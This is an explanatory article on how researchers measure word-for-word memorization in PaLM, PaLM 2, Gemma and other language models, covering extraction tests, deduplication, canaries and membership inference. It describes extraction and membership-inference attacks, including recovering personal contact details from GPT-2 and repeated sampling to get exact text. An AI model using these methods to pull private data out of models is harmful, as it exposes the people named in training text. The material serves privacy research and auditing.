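# PaLM 2 and PaLM: how much training text each model reproduces word for word

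## How do researchers measure whether a language model repeats its training text?

PaLM and PaLM 2 are large language models that Google introduced in 2022 and 2023. Such models process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and learn by predicting the next token in a very large body of training text. According to Google's *PaLM 2* page, the newer model is smaller than PaLM and was trained on a more multilingual mix of text. Google also reported in 2023 that PaLM 2 reproduced less of its training text word for word than PaLM did.

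Word-for-word repetition matters for privacy because even a training set built entirely from public web pages contains names, phone numbers and addresses. Carlini (2020), in *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models*, described how a short, odd-looking prompt led GPT-2, an earlier model from OpenAI, to write out a particular person's full name, phone number, email address and physical address. The details had been online as contact information for a software project, but Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, still count this as a privacy violation because the details appear outside the setting they were meant for.

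Copyright disputes concern whether a model's output, or the model itself, contains a copy of a protected work. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the rulings as of January 2026. US courts had found in two cases that training a language model can be fair use, a defence against infringement claims. In both cases, they noted that the plaintiffs had brought no compelling evidence that the models reproduced their works. A German court had ruled against OpenAI, holding that both the reproduced text and the text memorized inside the model can be infringing copies. That decision was then under appeal.

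### The 50-plus-50-token test

Verbatim memorization means that a model continues a training passage exactly as it appears in the training data. Researchers usually test for it by giving the model the start of a training passage and checking whether it produces the rest, a method called discoverable extraction. Ahmed and colleagues describe a version with 100-token passages as the standard one, both in research and in the reports that companies publish with new models.

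1. Draw a sample of documents from the training data. For *Gemma* (2024), a report on a family of small open models, the Gemma Team at Google DeepMind drew 10,000 documents from each part of the training data, following the method of the PaLM 2 report.
2. Take 100 consecutive tokens from each document and give the model the first 50 as its prompt.
3. Let the model write 50 more tokens by greedy decoding. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, adds it to the text and repeats.
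4. Compare the result with the real continuation. If all 50 tokens match, the passage scores 1. If even one differs, it scores 0.

The memorization rate is the share of tested passages that score 1. For $N$ passages, with $z$ for the real text and $\hat{z}$ for what the model wrote,

$$\text{memorization rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{z}^{(i)}_{51:100} = z^{(i)}_{51:100}\right]$$

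where the bracket counts as 1 if the two stretches of text are identical and 0 otherwise.

This measurement takes little compute with greedy decoding, because one run per passage is enough. Chatbots normally pick their tokens with some randomness, so the same prompt can give many different answers. Under greedy decoding, a given model always produces the same output for the same prompt, as *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) points out.

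In this invented example, the prompt and continuation are shortened to ten tokens each, and every word counts as one token. The training data contains the notice "The Harwick allotment society will hold its annual seed swap in March, and members should phone Ruth Ellery on 555-0142." The prompt is the text up to and including "seed swap". Model A continues with "in March, and members should phone Ruth Ellery on 555-0142" and scores 1. Model B writes "in March, and members can phone Ruth Ellery on 555-0142" and scores 0 because it has "can" instead of "should". Model C writes "on Sunday afternoon in the village hall, with free tea" and also scores 0. B and C get the same score, although B's output includes Ruth Ellery's phone number.

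Near misses happen with real models too. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, show one from Pythia 12B, an open research model. Its greedy output matched the training text for 36 tokens. The correct 37th token was only the model's second choice, and from there the output drifted away from the original, so the passage scored zero. To catch some of these cases, the Gemma Team also counted approximate memorization, which accepts a continuation within an edit distance of 10% of the true text. (Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other.)

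Using 50 tokens is a convention that not all studies follow. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) uses prompts and continuations of 16, 32 or 50 tokens. A model that reproduces the next 16 tokens may well fail on the next 50, so a rate from one setup is a poor guide to the rate in another.

### From an attack to a rate

The test grew out of an attack on GPT-2 that Carlini and colleagues posted in December 2020 and published in 2021. Without access to the training data, they had the model generate 600,000 samples and ranked these by several signs of memorization, such as GPT-2 assigning a text a much higher probability than a smaller model did. They used these rankings to pick 1,800 samples to check by hand. Web searches, followed by OpenAI's check against the training data, identified 604 distinct memorized examples. Of these, 46 contained the names of people outside the news, and 32 contained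 contact details, half of them for private individuals.

This attack showed that outsiders could extract personal details from a model, but it gave no useful estimate of how much GPT-2 had memorized. The count left out any memorized text that the attackers' prompts failed to bring up or that they had no time to check. The 604 examples therefore imply only that at least 0.00000015% of the training data was memorized.

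In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) prompted models with passages drawn from their public training data. They mainly studied GPT-Neo, a family of four models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). All four were trained on the Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes of text. The researchers estimated that at least 1% of the Pile was extractable from the largest model.

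A match does not always mean that the model memorized the passage. Some text, such as a run of consecutive numbers or a stock phrase, is so predictable that any competent model would complete it. To see how much this matters, the team gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on a different dataset. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages correctly, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Predictable text therefore explains a small part of the matches, and most of the rest appears to be memorized.

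They also found three trends:

- **Model size.** Within a family, larger models memorized 2 to 5 times more than smaller ones.
- **Repetition.** The more often a passage occurred in the training data, the more likely the model was to reproduce it.
- **Prompt length.** The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of the test passages from 50-token prompts and 65% from 450-token prompts.

The last two percentages come from a sample with a much higher proportion of repeated text than the Pile. The team needed such a sample to study repetition, because a random draw would include hardly any heavily repeated passages. On a separate, uniformly random sample, the largest model completed only about 7% of passages and the smallest about 4%, even with 950 tokens of prompt. The makeup of the sample can therefore change the rate more than switching models does.

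### Which of the trends still hold

GPT-Neo is now an old model. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) repeated the measurement on 20 models from six families, the largest with 32 billion parameters. They used prompts and continuations of 32 tokens each.

The size trend survives within families: the memorization rate rose roughly in step with the logarithm of model size. PaLM seems to follow the same pattern. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) compared PaLM models of 62 billion and 540 billion parameters on famous speeches, song lyrics and similar texts, and the larger one was much more capable of reproducing them. (This was a looser test, since the researchers had to guess what was in PaLM's training data.)

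Model size is a poor guide to how much models from different families memorize. Chen and colleagues found rates that differed by up to a factor of 100, from nearly 10% for StarCoder, a family trained only on computer code, down to the first generation of OLMo, a family of open research models. The third generation of OLMo had a lower rate than the second at the same sizes, which they attributed to its larger training set. Carlini and colleagues had seen a hint of this in 2022, when they tested OPT, a family whose training data overlapped with the Pile. Its 66-billion-parameter model reproduced a smaller fraction of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo. They could not tell whether more careful data preparation had reduced memorization or whether OPT had memorized other text. The same problem affects any comparison of two models with different training data.

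On repetition, Chen and colleagues offer only indirect support. Memorized passages tended to consist of more frequent tokens, but some rare text was memorized and some frequent text was not. A controlled experiment by Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, is better evidence. They inserted chosen passages into training data up to 256 times each, with the number of copies assigned at random, and trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. More copies meant more memorization, and the larger model needed fewer of them. They also varied the size of the training set. The same number of copies left a weaker trace among 500 billion tokens than among 100 billion, so what counts is how often a passage occurs relative to everything else. (Developers can lower that frequency directly by removing repeated text, which is called deduplication.)

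The prompt-length trend needs the most qualification. Chen and colleagues did not test it directly, but Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) did in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, using prompts of 32, 64 and 128 tokens. In all three models they tested, the true continuation became more probable as the prompt grew. Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) found in *Positional Fragility in LLMs* that the trend depends on the prompt's position in the context window, the stretch of text a model handles at once. They trained models on book passages and took prompts from different positions in the window. At the very start of the window, short prompts worked best, and longer ones reduced recall in the smaller models. Further in, longer prompts helped, but recall never reached the level it had at the start. A test that always uses the opening of a document, as the Gemma Team's did,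 may therefore measure recall where it is strongest, at least for documents that also opened the window during training.

### Extraction and membership inference

Extraction is easy to confuse with membership inference, another privacy attack, in which the attacker already has a text and tries to determine whether it was in the training data. The model does not have to reproduce the text. Carlini and colleagues call membership inference the least revealing kind of privacy attack, but their GPT-2 study used it to choose which generated samples to check.

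The attack works because a model tends to assign a slightly higher probability to text it has trained on than to comparable text it has not seen. But some texts are probable even to a model that never trained on them. Strong versions of the attack account for this by training many additional models, some with the text in question and some without it, and checking which group the target model resembles. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models to test how well this works at scale. They scored the attack by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen training text above a randomly chosen unseen one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Under typical training conditions, with a single pass through the data, the AUC stayed below 0.7. For one small model, training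 twice on half the data instead of once on all of it raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74.

Repetition also makes passages easier to detect. In the largest model that Wei and colleagues tested, simpler attacks scored between 0.52 and 0.58 on passages inserted once, barely better than guessing, and above 0.98 on passages inserted 64 times. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily an example could be extracted and how well membership inference worked on it.

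## What did Google find when it compared PaLM 2 with PaLM, and why might the rate have fallen?

Google tested PaLM 2 and PaLM on training text that the two models shared, and PaLM 2 reproduced less of it. The test counted exact matches of 50 tokens. This account relies on later papers' descriptions of the test, mainly the one in *Gemma*, which explain the method but do not give the two rates. The Gemma Team used 10,000 documents from each part of the training data, and PaLM 2's sample may have been a different size. Google also studied repeated text in the two models.

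Testing both models on text that appears in both training sets makes the comparison fairer. A model is unlikely to reproduce a passage it wasn't trained on, so testing only on PaLM's training data would make PaLM 2 appear to memorize less than it does. Testing each model on its own data could also skew the comparison, because one dataset may contain more text that is easy to memorize. Even with shared text, the two models may have trained on a passage a different number of times, and on different amounts of other text.

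### The shared subset and Gemma's second measurement

The Gemma Team first used the shared-subset method to compare Gemma with the PaLM and PaLM 2 models closest to it in size. Gemma's memorization rate was far lower than theirs. The team attributed this to Gemma's training data overlapping even less with the PaLM models' data than theirs did with each other. It then estimated the rate across Gemma's entire training set, which it considered more reliable, and got a result comparable to PaLM's.

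An invented example shows how both measurements can be right. Suppose that a new model shares 10% of its training data with an older one, and that it has memorized 0.2% of the shared text and 1% of the rest. Its overall rate is

$$0.10 \times 0.2\% + 0.90 \times 1\% = 0.92\%$$

Suppose the older model has memorized 0.9% of its training data, and the same percentage of the shared text. The new model's rate is then less than a quarter of the old one's on the shared text, but slightly higher across all their training data.

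Models memorize some kinds of text more readily than others, so the memorization rate for text shared by two training sets can differ from the rate for the rest. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024) found that both Gemma and Gemma 2 memorized more from code, wiki and science sources than from other sources. If the shared text is mostly ordinary web pages, the test will miss what the newer model memorized from code.

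Gemma's low first result may also have a simpler explanation. *Gemma* does not specify which passages that measurement used. If they were the ones that PaLM and PaLM 2 had in common, many of them were not in Gemma's training text, so it could hardly have memorized them. PaLM 2's own test did not have this problem, since PaLM and PaLM 2 had both trained on the text.

The text shared by both models may not represent PaLM 2's training data as a whole. *Google's new AI training data fivefold larger than predecessors*, in Computing, cites a CNBC report that PaLM 2 trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, nearly five times as many as PaLM. If those counts reflect distinct text, the shared text made up at most slightly over a fifth of PaLM 2's training data, even if Google reused everything from PaLM.

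With proportions like these, the untested text could easily reverse the result. Suppose PaLM's memorization rate was the same throughout its training data, while PaLM 2 memorized the shared fifth of its data at half that rate and the other four-fifths at a rate only 12.5% higher than PaLM's. The two models' overall rates would then be equal. There is no evidence that this happened. PaLM 2 did reproduce less of the shared text, and the Gemma case only raises the question of whether it also reproduced less of the rest of its training data.

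Predictable text also complicates these measurements, because a model can complete it without having memorized it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) proposes measuring how often the model completes comparable passages from outside its training data, and subtracting that from its rate on training text. Raw rates were far higher for 10-token continuations than for 50-token ones, but so were the rates on unseen text. When the threshold for counting a match was set so that only about 0.1% of unseen passages passed, the 50-token test gave the stronger evidence of memorization, with a corrected rate of 2.64% compared with 1.06% for 10 tokens.

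A correction like this can change the gap between two models as well. On the uniformly random sample that Carlini and colleagues used, the largest GPT-Neo model scored 7% and the smallest 4%. GPT-2 XL, which was not trained on the Pile, scored 2%. Subtracting that 2% as a rough allowance for predictable text leaves 5% and 2%, so the larger model's rate goes from less than twice the smaller model's to two and a half times as high. Google says PaLM 2 is more capable than PaLM, so it may also be better at completing text it has never seen. If so, the raw rates understate how much memorization fell on the shared subset.

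### Deduplication

Google filtered duplicate documents out of PaLM 2's training data to reduce memorization, and it names no other change made for that purpose. It does not say how many duplicates it removed or whether it had filtered PaLM's data in a similar way.

Large web datasets contain a lot of repeated text. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a collection of English web pages. When models trained on such datasets wrote without a prompt, they copied over 1% of their output word for word from the training data. Models trained on deduplicated data produced memorized text ten times less often.

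The survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) cites Kandpal and colleagues' finding that models generate a passage present ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one present once. If that held for every passage, a model would almost never generate such a passage unprompted after nine of its ten copies were removed. The PaLM 2 test is more likely to elicit memorized text, though, because it prompts the model with the training text itself.

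Carlini and colleagues measured what deduplication does in a prompted test. They used three models that Lee and colleagues had trained, each with 1.5 billion parameters:

- one trained on C4 as it was;
- one trained on C4 without documents that were near-duplicates of others;
- one trained on C4 after the deletion of any 50-token string that occurred more than once.

For text that occurred fewer than 35 times in the original C4, the first model completed 3.6% of passages and the third 1.2%. Deduplication reduced memorization of passages repeated up to about 100 times but not of those repeated more often. Passages with at least 408 copies were easier to extract than any less repeated group, even from the models trained on deduplicated data. The researchers attribute this to missed duplicates, which they say are inevitable with any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text, partly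 because a duplicate can reasonably be defined in several ways.

The only deduplication Google describes for PaLM 2 is removing duplicate documents. This can leave many copies of a software licence in the training data if thousands of otherwise different files include it. The threefold drop came from the version of C4 with repeated strings deleted, so it may overstate how much removing duplicate documents reduced word-for-word reproduction in PaLM 2.

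Other experiments found that deduplication had a smaller effect. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) compared two versions of the Pythia models, one trained on the Pile and the other on a deduplicated copy. The largest model trained on the original Pile had memorized 1.62% of its training sequences, and the deduplicated models memorized only slightly less than their counterparts. One likely reason is that the deduplicated models went through their data one and a half times, which restored some of the repetition that deduplication had removed.

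*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) found no significant difference between C4 and a version with about 3% of its documents removed as near-duplicates. However, it used a different measure, which is how much better models predict a text when they have trained on it than when they have not. A text with many near-copies scores low on this measure even before deduplication, because a model that has not trained on one copy will usually have trained on another. The result is therefore weak evidence that deduplication fails to reduce word-for-word copying, though it suggests that deduplication has little effect on the memorization of unusual text.

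Even perfect deduplication would leave some copying. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examined the passages that Comma, a model trained on the Common Pile dataset, copied when given a prefix to continue. It counted how often the first 50 tokens of each copied passage appeared in the training data. They appeared 100 times or more for 40% of the passages and exactly once for 19%.

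Deduplication is still the explanation with the most direct support. Google did it to reduce word-for-word reproduction, and a controlled experiment shows that it can cut the rate severalfold on moderately repeated text. How much it contributed here depends on how much repetition remained in PaLM's data, which is unknown.

### Model size, training data and training method

PaLM 2 is also smaller than PaLM, and within a family smaller models memorize less. Its smaller size probably lowered PaLM 2's rate, but by an unknown amount. In the sample with a high share of repeated text, Carlini and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in size went with a rise of 19 percentage points in the share of passages completed. This figure can't be applied to PaLM 2, because the sample was unusual and Google's page on the model gives no parameter count. The low rates of the OPT models also show that other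 differences between families can outweigh size.

The volume of training data may matter about as much. If the CNBC figure is right, PaLM 2 was trained on about five times as much text as PaLM, so a passage that occurred equally often in both training sets made up about a fifth as large a share of PaLM 2's. Wei and colleagues found that a fivefold dilution weakened memorization. Dilution probably weakens it in PaLM too, though the size of the effect may differ because their models had at most 8 billion parameters.

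The mix of training data has a less direct effect. PaLM 2 was trained on more languages and more varied material, such as scientific papers and mathematics. Both models were tested on the same passages, but a different mix can change how many related or partly identical passages appear elsewhere in each model's training data. Adding text in other languages also dilutes the English text, as any other increase in data would.

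Finally, the training method might have lowered the rate. Google says that PaLM 2 had an improved architecture and trained on "a variety of different tasks". Some evidence suggests that the training task affects memorization. Carlini and colleagues tested T5, a family of models that learn by filling in words deleted from a text instead of predicting the next one. A T5 model with 3 billion parameters memorized 3.5% of passages repeated 100 times, while a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion memorized 53.6%.

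This comparison is not clear-cut, because the two models had different tasks and training datasets. T5 had to restore the 15% of tokens that the researchers had removed at random, while GPT-Neo had to continue from a prompt. It is also uncertain how closely PaLM 2's tasks resembled T5's.

*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* offers another hint that something besides model size affects memorization. Two versions of GPT-3, reportedly the same size, differed considerably in how much well-known text they reproduced, though the researchers did not know what the models were trained on.

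Most of these changes would tend to lower PaLM 2's rate on the shared text, and Google made them together. The comparison with PaLM supports the claim that PaLM 2, with all the changes combined, reproduced less of the shared text, but it cannot show which changes were responsible. Separating their effects would require models that differ in one respect at a time, such as two versions of PaLM 2 trained with and without the duplicate documents.

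### Rates in later Google models

Google's later evaluations moved away from shared text and measured each model on a sample of its own training data.

| Model | Sample | Exact-match rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma (2024) | Whole training set | Comparable to PaLM's |
| Gemma 2 (2024) | Uniform sample of the whole training set | Below 0.1% |
| Gemma 3 (2025) | Large sample from across the training data | Much lower than earlier Gemma and Gemini models |
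| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | More than 700,000 documents from across the training data | Much lower than Google's earlier large models |

The trend is clearly downward. These samples cover whole training sets, which avoids the shared-subset problem but means that each model is tested on different text. Some of the decline could therefore come from training data that is harder to memorize. That would still be an improvement in what the models reproduce, but it would be weaker evidence of how readily they memorize a given passage.

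The training method also changed. The two smaller Gemma 2 models and all the Gemma 3 models were trained by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the probabilities that a larger one assigns to each possible next token. This trains the small model less directly to predict the exact word in the training text, so it might reduce verbatim memorization. Google DeepMind adopted distillation for Gemma 2 to improve the smaller models' performance, and tested its effect on performance but not on memorization.

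In the Gemma 3 family, model size also mattered less than the older GPT-Neo results suggest. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) found only a marginal difference in memorization between the models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, although the one with 1 billion memorized less. The larger models were trained on more text, which could have offset the effect of size. This explanation fits the step from 4 to 12 billion parameters, where the training data tripled from 4 trillion to 12 trillion tokens. It fits the step from 12 to 27 billion less well, because the model more than doubled in size while the data grew only to 14 trillion tokens.

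At such low rates, sample size matters. If a model has memorized 0.01% of its training passages, a random sample of 10,000 will contain one memorized passage on average, and more than a third of samples that size will contain none. A sample of 700,000 will contain about 70, enough for a usable estimate. The Gemma Team drew 10,000 documents from each part of its data, which was enough to find large differences, but a zero for any one part would have been weak evidence that the model had memorized nothing from it.

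A model can also have a lower memorization rate and still memorize as much text in total. The 7-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on 6 trillion tokens, and the largest Gemma 2 model trained on 13 trillion. If the rate had only halved between them, the Gemma 2 model would have memorized about as much text as the Gemma model.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) mentions filtering the training data to reduce "the risk of recitation" but gives no memorization rate, so there is no newer figure for the Gemma series.

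## What do planted passages and tests in many languages show about rare text?

An average memorization rate can hide a much higher rate for rare text. If one training passage in 10,000 contains a private person's contact details, a model could memorize every such passage and raise its overall rate by only 0.01 percentage points. A random sample could easily miss a difference that small.

Researchers can test rare text by planting canaries, which are artificial passages that they add to the training data a known number of times. After training, they prompt the model with the start of a canary and check whether it reproduces the rest, as they do with real text. They could also test real rare passages, but they would first have to find them, and they often wouldn't know how many copies the training data held.

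### The exposure score

Carlini, Liu and colleagues introduced the method of planting passages in *The Secret Sharer* (2018). They added the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on it. The model completed the number when given the sentence up to "078-". It was much smaller than its training data, so it could not have stored all the text.

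A model can also hold information about a secret without producing it when prompted. In another run, the team planted "The random number is 281265017". After the words "The random number is", the model's most probable next digit was 0, not 2, so greedy decoding would have failed at the first digit. But the model gave the full planted number a higher probability than any of the other 999,999,999 nine-digit strings. The second most probable string differed by one digit and was about one-fifteenth as probable.

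The exposure score measures this hidden knowledge. It ranks every possible secret from most to least probable according to the model and looks up the planted one:

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2(\text{number of possible secrets}) - \log_2(\text{rank of the planted secret})$$

The planted number ranked first among a billion, so its exposure was about 30, the maximum. If it had ranked 1,000th, its exposure would have been about 20, and an attacker who followed the model's ranking would have needed 1,000 guesses. Random guessing would have taken about 500 million on average. A secret the model has not memorized typically ranks in the middle, which gives an exposure of 1. The maximum depends on the number of possible secrets and is 13.3 for a four-digit code, so scores for different kinds of canary are not directly comparable.

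The team also tested Smart Compose, a Google tool that suggests how to finish sentences in emails and was trained on millions of users' emails. They planted phrases of random words, called canaries, among about a billion training sequences. The model showed no sign of memorizing very rare canaries, and even 10,000 copies gave an exposure of only 10, too low for the team to extract the phrase. In a translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs, one copy had a similar effect and four were enough for full memorization. Ten thousand copies in a billion is the same proportion as one in 100,000, which fits the later finding that relative frequency matters. The close match may be partly luck, since the two models and their canaries differed.

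### How PaLM 2's canaries resemble real text

Google's canaries for PaLM 2 were closer to ordinary writing. Google made them by randomly altering samples of real text, so that each shared features of natural data but still stood out from it. *MADLAD-400* (Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a Google collection of web text in 419 languages, describes this approach but not PaLM 2's results.

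Kudugunta and colleagues built canaries in a similar way. The examples below are invented. They use chunks of five words and start from two documents, "The ferry leaves the north pier at nine and returns" and "Soak the beans overnight then simmer them with bay leaves".

| Canary | Construction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interleaved | Alternating 20-token chunks from two real documents, in their original order | The ferry leaves the north soak the beans overnight then pier at nine and returns simmer them with bay leaves |
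| Real prefix | 100 tokens of a real document, then random tokens | The ferry leaves the north glove seven viola under tract |
| Shuffled | All the tokens of one real document in random order | at north ferry and the nine returns the pier leaves |
| Fully random | Tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary | plum eleven harbour quickly bracket of tin |

Suppose researchers plant the interleaved canary ten times. After training, they prompt the model with the first ten words, which end in "soak the beans overnight then". A model that had never seen the canary would probably continue the recipe. If the model instead switches back to "pier at nine and returns" and then finishes the recipe, it has almost certainly memorized the canary, because memorizing the two original documents would not be enough to predict where the canary switches between them.

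The MADLAD-400 team planted about 1.9 million canaries, counting repeats, or roughly 0.0026% of the training data. They planted fewer in smaller languages to avoid harming the model's performance in those languages. In the web text, each of the largest languages has 4,020 distinct canaries, some repeated 100 times. The smallest languages that received any have four, three planted once and one planted twice. The canaries are therefore least informative for the languages with the least data. The team intended them for later research and tested its own model on real text instead.

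### Canary design and the measured result

No model could guess a random string, so a model that reproduces one must have memorized it. But real private data is more often a name and a phone number in an ordinary sentence. A canary that resembles such a sentence is more realistic, but a model may guess parts of it, so researchers need a control group of similar canaries that they leave out of training.

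*The Secret Sharer* recommends estimating the worst case with canaries very unlike the rest of the data. Newer evidence suggests that random text is not always the worst case. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 (trained the finished model further) on emails from the energy company Enron. They compared several types of canary, including random tokens, real emails, filled-in templates and emails written by a language model with varying amounts of randomness. For each type, they planted 3,000 canaries and held back another 3,000 as controls.

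Which canaries gave the strongest signal depended on the attack. In membership inference, the most random of the model-written emails were the easiest to detect, while fully random tokens were harder to detect unless the team repeated them 30 times. When the model had to complete the last 10 tokens of a canary from the first 50, moderately random emails gave the strongest signal. So a low extraction rate for random strings is weak evidence that more natural text is safe. This may be less true of a model trained from scratch, because Mitchell and colleagues mostly used a form of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. When they adjusted more parameters, the canaries that the model memorized best were more random.

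Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, found that other design choices can matter even more. The OpenAI team fine-tuned models to produce answers containing four-digit codes, then measured exposure with the code removed from the prompt. In one experiment, they trained GPT-OSS-20B, one of the company's open models, on banking queries. Median exposure stayed below 1.2 even after 64 appearances when the training prompt also showed the code, but reached the maximum of 13.3 within 16 appearances when the prompt hid it. When the code is in the prompt, the model can learn to copy it rather than memorize it.

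Exposure also depended on when the planted text appeared in training. Eight appearances in the first fifth of training gave the same model a median exposure of 3.7, while eight in the last fifth gave the maximum. The learning rate, which sets how strongly each example changes the model, was constant in that test. In the team's image-and-text models, later placement lowered exposure when the learning rate shrank during training.

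The other canaries in the data also affected the result. Canaries shown to GPT-OSS-20B four times had a median exposure of 3.4 when all the canaries appeared four times, but reached the maximum when others appeared more often. The MADLAD-400 canaries also vary in how often they repeat, so the same effect could inflate the scores of the rarer ones. The effect is probably much weaker there, because the banking experiment's 64 canaries, shown eight times each, made up 5% of the training examples, about 2,000 times the share in MADLAD-400.

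*Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts* (2026) reports that canary design, later fine-tuning data and the test itself jointly determine whether a model appears to have memorized a canary. Comparing two models' canary results is therefore fair only if the canaries, their placement and the test are the same for both.

### Languages with little training data

Google trained PaLM 2 on more languages than PaLM, so the training text the two models share may be least informative about the added languages. Kudugunta and colleagues cite the PaLM 2 report for the concern that models may be more likely to memorize text in languages with little training data. One plausible reason is repetition, since their own translation models could train on the text in such a language up to ten times.

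They tested a translation model with 3 billion parameters on 2,000 sequences per language. In the same-language setting, the model was asked to reproduce its input, so repeating the prompt was not evidence of memorization. They counted a passage as memorized only if the model, given 50 tokens, went on to produce the next 50 as well. They found no memorization in 257 of 370 languages. When the model translated into a different language, they found none in 130 of 146. Some languages with little data had higher rates, but memorization was not strongly linked to the amount of data.

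With samples of 2,000 passages, a score of zero is weak evidence that a model memorized nothing in a language, because a model that had memorized 0.1% of the language's passages would still score zero about 14% of the time. Accepting near matches also reduced the number of languages with no detected memorization from 257 to 208.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Path*, did find a link, in a study of 95 languages. They argue that a simple comparison across all languages misses it because a model can apply what it learns from one language to similar ones. A small language with large, close relatives is in a different position from an isolated one. They therefore linked languages that a model represents in similar ways internally, and compared only linked pairs. With $m$ for a language's memorization score and $t$ for its number of training tokens, their correlation is

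$$\rho_G = \frac{\sum (m_i-m_j)(t_i-t_j)}{\sqrt{\sum (m_i-m_j)^2 \, \sum (t_i-t_j)^2}}$$

where each sum runs over the linked pairs. The result is negative if, overall, the language with less data in a pair tends to have the higher memorization score.

In mGPT-1.3B, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, the ordinary correlation between the amount of training data in a language and exact-match memorization was 0.22, which suggests slightly more memorization in languages with more data. Among similar languages, the correlation was −0.49, which suggests the opposite. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the two correlations were 0.18 and −0.13, so the evidence from exact matches is uneven. The negative correlations were stronger (−0.63 and −0.78) when memorization was measured by the probability the model assigned to the true continuation, but that probability is also higher for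 text that is merely predictable.

Several differences could explain why the two studies disagree:

- **The comparison.** Kudugunta and colleagues looked for a link across all languages. Luo and colleagues also found only weak or inconsistent links for exact matches when they did that.
- **The type of model.** The MADLAD-400 translation model has one part that reads the input and another that writes the output. Luo and colleagues tested models with this structure too, the mT5 family, and their exact-match correlations among similar languages were close to zero, some positive and some negative.
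- **The test.** Luo and colleagues asked for only 15 tokens and sampled up to 50,000 passages per language. Shorter continuations are easier to match, and larger samples make small differences between languages easier to detect.

The short continuations may also have exaggerated the link. Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, often cut words in smaller languages into more pieces. Satvaty, Visman and colleagues (2025) found in *Memorization is Language-Sensitive* that, with the Pythia tokenizer, text that took 32 tokens in English took an average of 53 in Dutch and 74 in Polish. Fifteen tokens may therefore cover less text in a small language and be easier to reproduce. The mGPT tokenizer is multilingual, which could reduce this problem.

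Satvaty and colleagues used the same documents in English, Dutch, Slovenian, Polish and Czech, so differences in subject matter could not explain the results. They also adjusted for token counts. Pythia's original training data contained little text in the four languages other than English. The model memorized more in those four when the documents were part of that data, but more in English when the team fine-tuned it on new documents. Membership inference consistently worked better on the four non-English languages. The study supports the concern about PaLM 2 more directly than the MADLAD-400 test does, but it covers only five languages and models of up to 1 billion parameters.

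Other differences between languages matter besides data volume. In *The Model's Language Matters*, Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2025) found that leakage from medical text in English, Spanish, French and Italian increased with the language's redundancy.

Text can also be rare in one language and common in another. Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025), in *OWL*, translated passages from 20 English novels into six languages that had no published translation of them. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, still identified the book and author 69% of the time, but filled in a missing character's name only 6% of the time. Recognizing a novel is much easier than reproducing it, and these novels are not rare in English.

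What looks like recall in many languages can also be guesswork. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) found that mGPT-13B could work out email addresses in many languages from names and common address patterns, whether or not the addresses were in its training data.

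## Does a lower word-for-word rate mean that less private data can leak?

A lower rate on the 50-token test is evidence that a model leaks less training text, but researchers disagree about how much leakage the test misses. *Gemma* describes discoverable extraction as "a reasonable upper-bound" on what a model has memorized. One reason to think so is that the test gives the model 50 tokens of the original text, which most attackers would not have. But Hayes and colleagues' study of probabilistic extraction found that the usual test undercounts memorized text because it gives the model only one attempt.

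### Repeated attempts

Probabilistic extraction measures the chance $q$ that a model reproduces a passage word for word when it picks its tokens with some randomness. Researchers can calculate $q$ without generating thousands of answers by running the model over the true text once and multiplying the probabilities of the correct tokens.

The chance that $n$ independent tries all fail is $(1-q)^n$. To get at least one success with probability $p$, an attacker therefore needs

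$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-q)}$$

In the Pythia 12B passage described earlier, greedy decoding failed only because of the 37th token. With random sampling, the model sometimes picks the correct token there and then usually finishes the passage, so $q$ is 16.2%. For a 95% chance of getting the exact text at least once, the formula gives $\log 0.05 / \log 0.838 \approx 16.95$, which rounds up to 17 tries. Needing 17 tries wouldn't stop someone looking for a phone number or a card number, because they can often check each candidate by other means.

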